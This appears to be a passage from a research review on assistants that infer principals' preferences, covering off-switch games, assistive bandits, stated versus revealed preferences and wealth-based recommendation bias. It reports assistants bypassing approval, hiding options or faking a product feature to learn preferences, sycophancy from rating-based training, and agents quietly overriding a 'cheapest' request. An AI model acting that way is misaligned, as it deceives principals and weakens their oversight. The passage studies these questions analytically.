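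A wrong estimate of the principal's rationality, β, has a less dramatic effect. If the assistant uses the *maximum likelihood* estimate, the θ under which the observed orders are most probable, its actions don't change. Under the Boltzmann model, only the product of β and θ affects how probable each order is. Doubling the assumed β therefore halves the estimated θ, which leaves the ranking of the actions the same. This doesn't hold for an assistant with a prior over θ. In the office-supplies table, for example, changing the assumed β changed what the assistant made. Milli and colleagues prove that a wrong β can change such an assistant's actions, but not that it would then do worse than an obedient one. Their result also covers only errors about the level of noise. If people's errors don't follow the Boltzmann model, the maximum likelihood assistant may go wrong too.

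The same estimate gives the assistant a way to detect missing features. After a single order, a maximum likelihood assistant should almost always want to do what the principal has just ordered, because some θ usually makes that order best. So the assistant can run this test:

1. Obey the first ten orders, whatever they are.
2. For each of them, estimate θ from that order alone and check whether the estimate recommends the same action.
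3. If the two agree nearly every time, start acting on the estimate from all the orders. If they often disagree, keep obeying.

In simulations, an assistant with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were missing. The commuter's assistant would fail the test on her first tram ticket and keep obeying her. But if the city had no bus, the assistant would pass. Her orders would look like those of someone who enjoys long journeys, so the assistant might book the slowest train for her next holiday.

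### A principal who is still learning what they like

People also make poor choices because they haven't yet found out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies an assistant for such a person. In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In the assistive version, the principal requests an option, the assistant decides which one to take, and only the principal sees the reward.

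If the principal already knows which option is best and usually requests it, the assistant can take the option requested most often so far. Its expected total loss then stays below a fixed limit, however long they play. The same rule can fail permanently if the principal is still learning.

Suppose somebody chooses each day between soup, which is always worth 0.5, and curry, which is worth 1 on 80 per cent of days and 0 otherwise. They start with curry, then request whichever has had the better average so far. One time in five, the first curry is worth 0, so they request soup from then on. An assistant that counts requests will conclude that the person prefers soup, and the person will lose an average of 0.3 a day without finding out that curry is better.

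A better assistant would still order curry occasionally, so that curry's average could recover. Chan and colleagues prove that this works if the principal requests the option with the best average so far more often than any other. The assistant keeps trying every option, but less and less often, and otherwise takes the most requested one. The share of poor choices then falls towards zero. The assistant doesn't need to know the rewards, but the principal must judge their past experience reasonably well.

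They then trained assistants for simulated principals who chose among four options over 50 rounds, with rewards of 0 or 1. This is how much total reward the assistant added or removed, compared with no assistant:

| How the principal chooses | Assistant models the learning correctly | Assistant thinks the principal already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, occasionally a random option | +2.13 | −3.95 |
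| Repeats an option after a 1, switches after a 0 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (picks each option with the probability that it is best) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (favours options that might be very good) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index (close to optimal) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, an assistant that mistook a learner for somebody who already knows what they like left the principal worse off than having no assistant. The exact learning rule sometimes mattered too. An assistant trained for the principal in the top row also helped those in the next three, so a designer who is unsure how people learn might start with that assistant. No assistant improved on the Gittins index, which already plays almost perfectly alone.

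### Why a worse learner can be easier to help

The principal in the second row of the table follows a rule called *win-stay-lose-shift*. The rule works poorly for someone acting alone, because they abandon the best option after every piece of bad luck and so keep making bad choices a fixed share of the time. Yet Chan and colleagues prove that an assistant can play optimally with this principal. The last reward was 1 if the principal requests the same option again and 0 if they request another. The assistant therefore knows every reward and can choose as well as if it had seen them all. In the experiment, this pair lost 3.5 compared with always taking the best option, while the best unassisted principal lost 3.2.

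Thompson sampling is a much more sensible way to learn alone, because it leads to poor choices less and less often. But its requests are partly random, so the assistant can infer less from them about what the principal has experienced.

Chan and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any assistant can do. If there are N options and the assistant takes a wrong one with probability at most f, the principal's requests so far must carry at least

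(1 − f) × log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which option is best. With 16 options and an error rate of 10 per cent, this is 2.6 bits. Across 12 simulated learning rules, those whose first five requests carried more information had clearly lower losses with an assistant (a correlation of −0.82).

Win-stay-lose-shift is an extreme case, since it relies on rewards of 0 or 1 and on an assistant that can intercept every request. The rule was much less appealing when the principal's own choices took effect, because each informative switch gave up some reward. All the principals were simulated, so the experiments don't show how much information real people's choices carry while they are learning. But the general point is convincing that an assistant that sees only choices needs a principal whose choices reflect the rewards they received, which even a principal with good judgement may not provide.

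### A principal who sees only part of the world

Even a principal who knows what they want and reasons perfectly can make a bad decision if they lack a relevant fact. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, add this possibility to the off-switch game. In their example, someone wants to delete some files. Only the principal knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version its code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

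| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the principal should approve only on version 2, for an average of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs version 1 code without asking and asks only about version 2 code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So the best assistant sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational principal whose goals it shares.

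If the assistant could tell the principal which code it has, the principal could make every decision and they would average 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal whenever the principal knows everything the assistant knows, or the assistant can pass all of it on. But in some games, giving the principal only a little more information, or allowing a few short messages, makes the best assistant defer less often.

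### Why a helpful assistant might hide information

An assistant may also control what its principal sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) ask whether an assistant that shares its principal's goals would ever have a reason to hide something. They call an action *observation interference* if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have given the principal a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if somebody who had the first could produce the second from it, perhaps with the help of random numbers, without knowing the true state of the world.

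One reason to interfere is that the assistant knows something it can't tell the principal. Suppose a principal is choosing from a list of versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which will work with the other software on the computer. If two of the five versions work, a principal who picks from the full list succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If the assistant hides the three that don't work, the principal always succeeds.

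Hiding an entry removes information, but the assistant's policy as a whole adds some, because a principal who knows the policy can infer that every version on the list works. Emmons and colleagues prove that when interference is judged by whole policies, some optimal pair of policies involves none. If the assistant has no private information, or can send the principal unlimited messages, some optimal pair also contains no interfering actions.

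The assistant may also want to find out what the principal prefers. In another example, a principal cares a lot about whether a computer has a fast graphics processor and only slightly about who made its CPU. At first she can choose only between two machines without a fast graphics processor, so her choice would reveal nothing about her stronger preference. The assistant can make one of them appear to have a fast graphics processor and see which she picks. If all preferences are equally likely, the trick lowers her reward by 0.5 on average, because she may end up with the wrong make of CPU. But the assistant later has to choose a machine for her when the right type is worth 10, and knowing her preference raises its expected reward from 5 to 10.

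This reason no longer applies if she can tell the assistant what she prefers, or if they have agreed on a code in which she signals her preference about graphics by choosing one of the two makes. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a principal who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. That defence is weak in this example, because the trick works only if she believes what she sees.

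The last reason comes from the principal's errors. Suppose somebody has to choose between two settings for a command. The better one is worth either 7 or 1, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. The assistant can show a manual that gives the exact values, or a summary that only says which setting is better. With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the results are:

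| What the principal reads | Value of the better setting | Chance of choosing it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 7 | 99.9% | 3.86 |
| | 1 | 73.1% | |
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |

The principal does better with the summary only when β is above about 0.77, because the summary stops the principal from being careless when little is at stake. A less reliable principal does better with the manual, because knowing that 7 is at stake prevents worse errors. A perfectly rational principal earns 4 with either one.

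This result depends entirely on how errors vary with the stakes. If the principal chose the wrong setting with the same probability e every time, both documents would yield 4 × (1 − e), and the assistant would have no reason to hide anything. The calculation also leaves out the more familiar reason to prefer a summary, that people misread long manuals.

Emmons and colleagues simulated the trade-off with a principal choosing among five products. Each product's value was the sum of two numbers. Only the principal could see the first, and for some products only the assistant could see the second. The assistant could hide products but not send messages. When the principal chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, in effect making the choice itself. When the principal was perfectly rational, hiding products helped only if the assistant had private information,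 and the more it had, the more hiding helped.

In all these cases the interference helps the principal, because the assistant shares the principal's goals and acts optimally. But an assistant that is wrong about which versions work would hide a working one, and the principal would have no way to notice.

### What the assistant has to know about the errors

An assistant can't learn how often its principal errs from behaviour alone, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave. So it matters how much each of these results requires it to know:

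| Decision | What the assistant has to know |
|---|---|
| Whether to wait for approval | Whether the error rate is below a threshold, which depends on its own confidence |
| Whether to follow an order | Which features matter to the principal, and the general form of the errors |
| How to help someone who is learning | Roughly how past rewards affect the next request |
| Whether to simplify what the principal sees | How the error rate changes with the stakes |

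The first requirement is by far the easiest to meet. In the photo example, the assistant only has to know whether e is above or below 46 per cent. If it thinks e is 0.5 when it is really 0.1, it deletes the photos without asking and earns 1 instead of 5.7. If it makes the opposite mistake, it asks and earns 0.5 instead of 1. Deferring too little therefore loses 4.7, while deferring too much loses only 0.5. With a more confident assistant, deferring too much can become the worse mistake, but that confidence needs to be justified.

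Milli and colleagues similarly think an assistant should eventually learn when to disobey orders, but should lean towards obedience while its model of people is poor. This seems right for ordinary adults giving orders about their own affairs, since the assistant is more likely to be missing something the person cares about than to be dealing with someone who can't tell what they want.

Nearly all the evidence for these results comes from mathematics and from simulations in which the researchers programmed the principals' errors. The Minecraft players in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues were real people, but they could see the blueprint, so their corrections were usually right. A harder test would be to give some players the wrong blueprint for part of the house and see whether the assistant could tell a change of plan from a mistake.

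## Whether people convey preferences better by choosing or by stating them

An assistant that can't tell a change of plan from a mistake could ask. Language models make this practical, because people can now describe what they want in ordinary sentences. People can also let an assistant look at their past choices, and it isn't obvious whether it should rely on those choices or on what people say they want.

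A statement can be more exact than a choice. In the office-supplies game, a principal with θ = 0.6 who acts as if alone makes two paperclips, and so does everybody else with θ above 0.5. Saying "a paperclip is worth one and a half times as much to me as a staple" would tell the assistant much more. But hardly anybody knows their preferences in this form, and some people are still finding out what they like. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, describe a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may buy a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if they had thought of it.

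The same traveller would easily reject that flight if they saw it next to a better one. People can choose without being good at describing what they want, but a few choices are always consistent with many different preferences, as the commuter's tram rides were.

Whether people's choices or their written statements convey their preferences better depends on how well they write and how much their choices reveal, and only an experiment can show this.

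### Thirteen lotteries and a prompt

Ellis and Huang had adults in the United States choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. The participants had at least a minute to write a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them, and they could look back at their choices while they wrote. They then chose for themselves from 13 new pairs similar to the first 13.

Each person's bonus came from one lottery, which either they had picked or an agent had picked using their choices or their prompt, so they had a reason to take every step seriously. They didn't know that the researchers would compare the agents' picks with their later choices, so they had no reason to force themselves to be consistent. Of the 296 people who finished, Ellis and Huang excluded six whose prompts were uninformative and 23 who had pasted in text, leaving 267.

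Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. This is how often an agent's picks matched the person's own, depending on what it received:

| Information about the person | Later choices predicted |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two choices from easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

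The difference between 71 and 74 per cent is statistically solid but small, about 0.4 of a question in 13. It looks larger compared with the 65 per cent that Claude scored knowing nothing about the person, because the prompt added 6 points to that score and the choices added 9.

Choices from just two hard pairs, in which the lotteries had similar average payments, did as well as the prompt. Choices from two easy pairs did not, presumably because nearly everybody makes the same choice in an easy pair, so it reveals little about the person. Further choices helped less and less.

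Claude also seems to have used the choices well. Ellis and Huang fitted a standard economic model of risk aversion to each person's 13 choices, and it predicted 75 per cent of the later ones, not significantly more than Claude did.

### Why the prompts fell short

Text can convey nearly all the useful information in the choices, as the 73 per cent for Claude's own prompts shows. Claude had the same information and instructions as the participants, but its prompts averaged 1,546 characters and theirs averaged 239. The participants used words such as "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude did, and Claude used words such as "expected" and "value" seven times as often as they did.

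Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. That is plausible, but Claude's prompts summarize the choices, so they don't show that people know what they want and merely write too little. A person could write 1,500 characters and still describe themselves wrongly. They also find that the two agents' accuracy differed less when a person's prompt was closer in meaning to Claude's, but this similarity explained only about 1 per cent of the variation, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

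Some preferences are also harder to describe than others. Suppose someone prefers a guaranteed $30 to an 80 per cent chance of $40. If we divide both chances by four, the options become a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $40, and many people switch to the chance of $40. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, rules this out, because dividing both chances by the same number can't change which option is better.

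The experiment gave each person four opportunities to show this kind of reversal or a related one. Among people who showed none, the prompt and the choices did about equally well. Each reversal lowered the prompt's accuracy by 4.1 points and the choices' accuracy by 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show reversals have more to explain. Someone who only weighs money against risk can say so in a line, but someone who also gives special weight to certainty has to mention that too, and may never have noticed it.

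### Whether people know which works for them

The agent with the choices did better for 46 per cent of participants, the agent with the prompt did better for 28 per cent, and they tied for the rest. These figures are weaker evidence about individuals than they seem, because the agents disagreed on only about three in 13 of the later choices. When they disagree about a pair of lotteries, exactly one of them is right, so after three disagreements one must be ahead, even if they would do equally well over a thousand questions.

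The averages imply that the agents disagreed on about 25 of every 100 choices. The agent given the choices was right on 14 of these, and the agent given the prompt was right on 11. A person would need far more than 13 questions to find out which agent suits them better.

Participants also chose which of the two agents should act for them. Excluding ties, 56 per cent picked the agent that turned out to be more accurate, which is not significantly better than chance. Most (82 per cent) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the poor choices came mainly from wrong expectations. Those who relied on their prompt expected it to be more accurate, but on average it was less accurate. Some people who picked the less accurate agent were probably just unlucky on two or three questions, but luck doesn't explain why the group that relied on prompts was wrong on average about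 which agent would do better.

The main results were similar when Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. GPT predicted only 71 per cent of people's later choices when it used prompts it had written from their earlier ones, but 74 per cent when it used Claude's prompts, so its weakness was in writing the prompts.

When the choices and the prompt pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67 per cent of the time and GPT followed it 49 per cent of the time. Ellis and Huang think this difference reflects how the two companies train their models. Two people who supply the same prompt and the same history may therefore get different decisions, without knowing why, if they use different models.

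### What the score rewards

Scoring an agent by how well it matches a person's later choices assumes that those choices show what the person wants. Suppose someone would, on reflection, always want the lottery with the higher average payment, but in 4 of the 13 pairs they get nervous and take the safer one. If they do this in the same kinds of pairs every time, an agent that learns the habit from their choices can score 100 per cent. An agent that follows the prompt "always take the higher average payment" scores 9 out of 13, or 69 per cent, although it makes every choice the person would endorse.

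This is the inversion problem of the smart pantry again. The experiment is good evidence that choices predict later choices slightly better than a short prompt does, but it can't show which better captures what people would want after thinking it over. Ellis and Huang suggest studying settings in which choices and prompts differ, for example because of temptation or because people want to look good. Wanting to look good would count against prompts, since people may describe the person they would like to be seen as.

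The objection is weaker for the easy pairs, where one lottery was either better by any reasonable standard or had a much higher average payment. On these pairs, the agent given the choices matched 99 per cent of people's picks, and the agent given the prompt matched 95 per cent. The prompt probably led to a worse result for the person in most of the additional mismatches.

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, report a similar gap, with the same weakness. They showed 50 people pairs of emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI help them answer. Afterwards, people ranked urgency as the most important factor, just ahead of the effort of writing. But their choices were strongly related to effort and had no measurable relation to urgency. A rule that weighted four factors as people said they did predicted 57.7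 per cent of the choices, compared with 58.9 per cent for equal weights and 61.3 per cent for weights based on behaviour.

Lai and colleagues go too far in concluding that designers should learn from behaviour instead of surveys, because nobody in their study received any help with an email. Someone who says urgency matters most might be wrong about their own choices and still be right about when help would do them the most good.

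### Asking people about the result

A better test is to build something from what people say or do, then ask them whether they like it. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*. They asked 400 people to each describe a feed they would like on the social network Bluesky. A language model then interviewed some of them about the feed's purpose, which topics belonged in it and which kinds of posts would spoil it. Someone who asks for light-hearted humour, for example, may not have considered how much sarcasm they want. The others received similar guidance in writing and revised their descriptions alone.

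After the interview, 48 per cent preferred the new feed, 29 per cent preferred the one built from their first description, and the rest had no preference. Among people who revised alone, preferences were split almost evenly. So people can say much more about what they want when somebody asks the right questions, and many like the result. However, the study didn't include a feed based on past choices, and people's first impressions of a feed may differ from their opinion after reading it for a month.

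Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested both written profiles and past ratings. A rating falls somewhere between a choice and a statement, since the person gives an explicit judgement but about a particular response. In 2023, participants in an earlier study called PRISM had rated responses from AI models and described how they wanted AI to behave. Two years later, 530 of them returned to talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. They rated each conversation from 0 to 100:

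| Chatbot | Rating compared with the unmodified model |
|---|---|
| Trained on everybody's past ratings | +4.3 |
| Also adapted to this person's past ratings | +5.8 |
| Given a written profile of this person | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from what people have in common, and adapting to the individual added only about 1.5 points. People were less likely to rank a chatbot first when it had a profile, but this isn't a fair test of stating preferences. Some profiles listed only facts such as age, gender and employment, and in others a language model had summarised the person's own statements together with their past ratings. The chatbots with profiles also gave shorter answers, and people tended to prefer longer ones. Once Kirk and colleagues accounted for length, a profile no longer significantly reduced a chatbot's chance of ranking first.

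Training on ratings also made the chatbots more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree and flatter. People rated sycophantic conversations higher, although Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term effects. A considered rating, like a choice, can therefore reflect what people enjoy now rather than what is good for them in the long term.

Less deliberate behaviour was an even worse guide to people's preferences. Kirk and colleagues recorded which chatbot people wrote to first and how much they wrote to each. These signals matched people's explicit favourite only about 30 to 39 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a random pick among four. Participants also preferred to be asked, rating methods that use explicit ratings or statements 74 out of 100 for acceptability on average, and methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history 52.

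One problem with stated preferences is that people state them too generally. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed the original PRISM data, in which 1,396 people first said how much they valued seven qualities in an AI's responses and then rated 29,347 responses. People who gave a quality high priority favoured models that other participants saw as strong on it, but they didn't favour individual responses that scored higher on an automatic measure of that quality.

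Concrete requests were more informative than general ones. People who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even in other conversations. An assistant can learn what to change from a request like "keep it short", but it learns very little when one more person asks it to be helpful, because participants already rated the importance of helpfulness at about 90 out of 100 on average.

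### When people are satisfied with a worse result

Satisfaction is an imperfect measure too. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents based on these interviews then traded with each other for a week without consulting anybody. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and participants on average rated the deals fair. Nearly half said they would pay for such a service.

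Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which it secretly gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model sold it for about $2.68 more and bought it for about $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Participants didn't notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was perfectly fair, they rated the stronger model's deals 4.05 and the weaker model's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the results from the weaker one.

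The participants were volunteers from the company that makes Claude, so their enthusiasm may not carry over to other people. Their failure to notice worse prices is harder to dismiss, since they knew what they had wanted to pay. Anyone who evaluates assistants only by user satisfaction could miss this kind of loss.

One agent inferred its principal's taste correctly but lacked information about what he owned, so it bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

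### What an assistant does with private information

An assistant with access to the man's past purchases could have avoided the second snowboard. In theory, extra information never hurts an assistant that uses it well. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested what current models actually do with such information.

Priyanshu and colleagues created 32 fictional users, all named Alex, covering every combination of five two-level traits: wealth, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The 16 wealthy users therefore had the same mix of other traits as the 16 poor ones. An agent had to recommend five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or graduate programmes. The request was the same for every user, and the prices never changed. In some runs the agent had no information about the user, while in others it could consult a profile or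 read ten emails. They tested 13 models in about 325,000 runs.

When the agents could look up the whole profile, most recommended more expensive options to wealthy users. For flights that cost between $91 and $883, the difference in average price was $198 with Claude Opus 4.8, $92 with GPT-5.5 and $13 with GPT-5-nano. Compared with an agent that knew nothing, the models on average recommended flights that cost $85 more to wealthy users and $51 less to poor ones. For insurance, they recommended plans that cost $172 a month more to wealthy users and $14 a month less to poor ones.

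This isn't necessarily a mistake when the user has only asked for "a flight". Richer people are probably more willing to pay for comfort, so wealth is evidence about θ, and an assistant that infers values should take it into account. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the users would have been better or worse off.

The defence fails when the user asks for the cheapest flight. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 mostly complied, with gaps of about $20 between the two groups. The models rarely mentioned that they had weighed cost against anything else, so a wealthy user would have had to search for flights themselves to discover the difference.

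Stating a precise limit worked better than asking for the "cheapest" flight. When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap nearly disappeared for most of the capable models. The limit itself explains some of this, because if the agent obeys it and the cheapest flight costs $91, the gap can't exceed $109. But a number also leaves less room for interpretation than "cheapest", which an agent can take to mean cheap for a rich person.

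Hiding information was less reliable. Blocking the financial part of the profile reduced the gap for flights to between −$11 and $17. Blocking the user's job instead left most of the gap, and GPT-5.5's gap for insurance grew from $122 to $171 a month. Agents could also infer wealth from emails when they had no profile. With access to all ten emails, the gap for flights averaged about a third of its size with the profile. The gap was sometimes larger when agents could open only two emails than when all ten were available, because they tended to choose the ones about money. Claude Opus 4.8's gap was $248 after two emails and $59 with access to all ten.

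These users were caricatures. A wealthy Alex had an email about $847,000 in capital gains, and a poor Alex had one about help to prevent an eviction. Real inboxes are more ambiguous, and real people can reply to a bad recommendation, which these users could not. The researchers also didn't try telling the agents to ignore wealth, which might have been enough to prevent the pattern. Still, the pattern appeared in models from four separate developers, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's training.

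A traveller may not need to share a tax return to get good recommendations. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, two informative choices were as useful as a written prompt. The experiment used lotteries, so it doesn't show that the same would hold for flights. But an assistant could ask a traveller to choose between a few pairs of real itineraries to learn something about how they weigh price against comfort.
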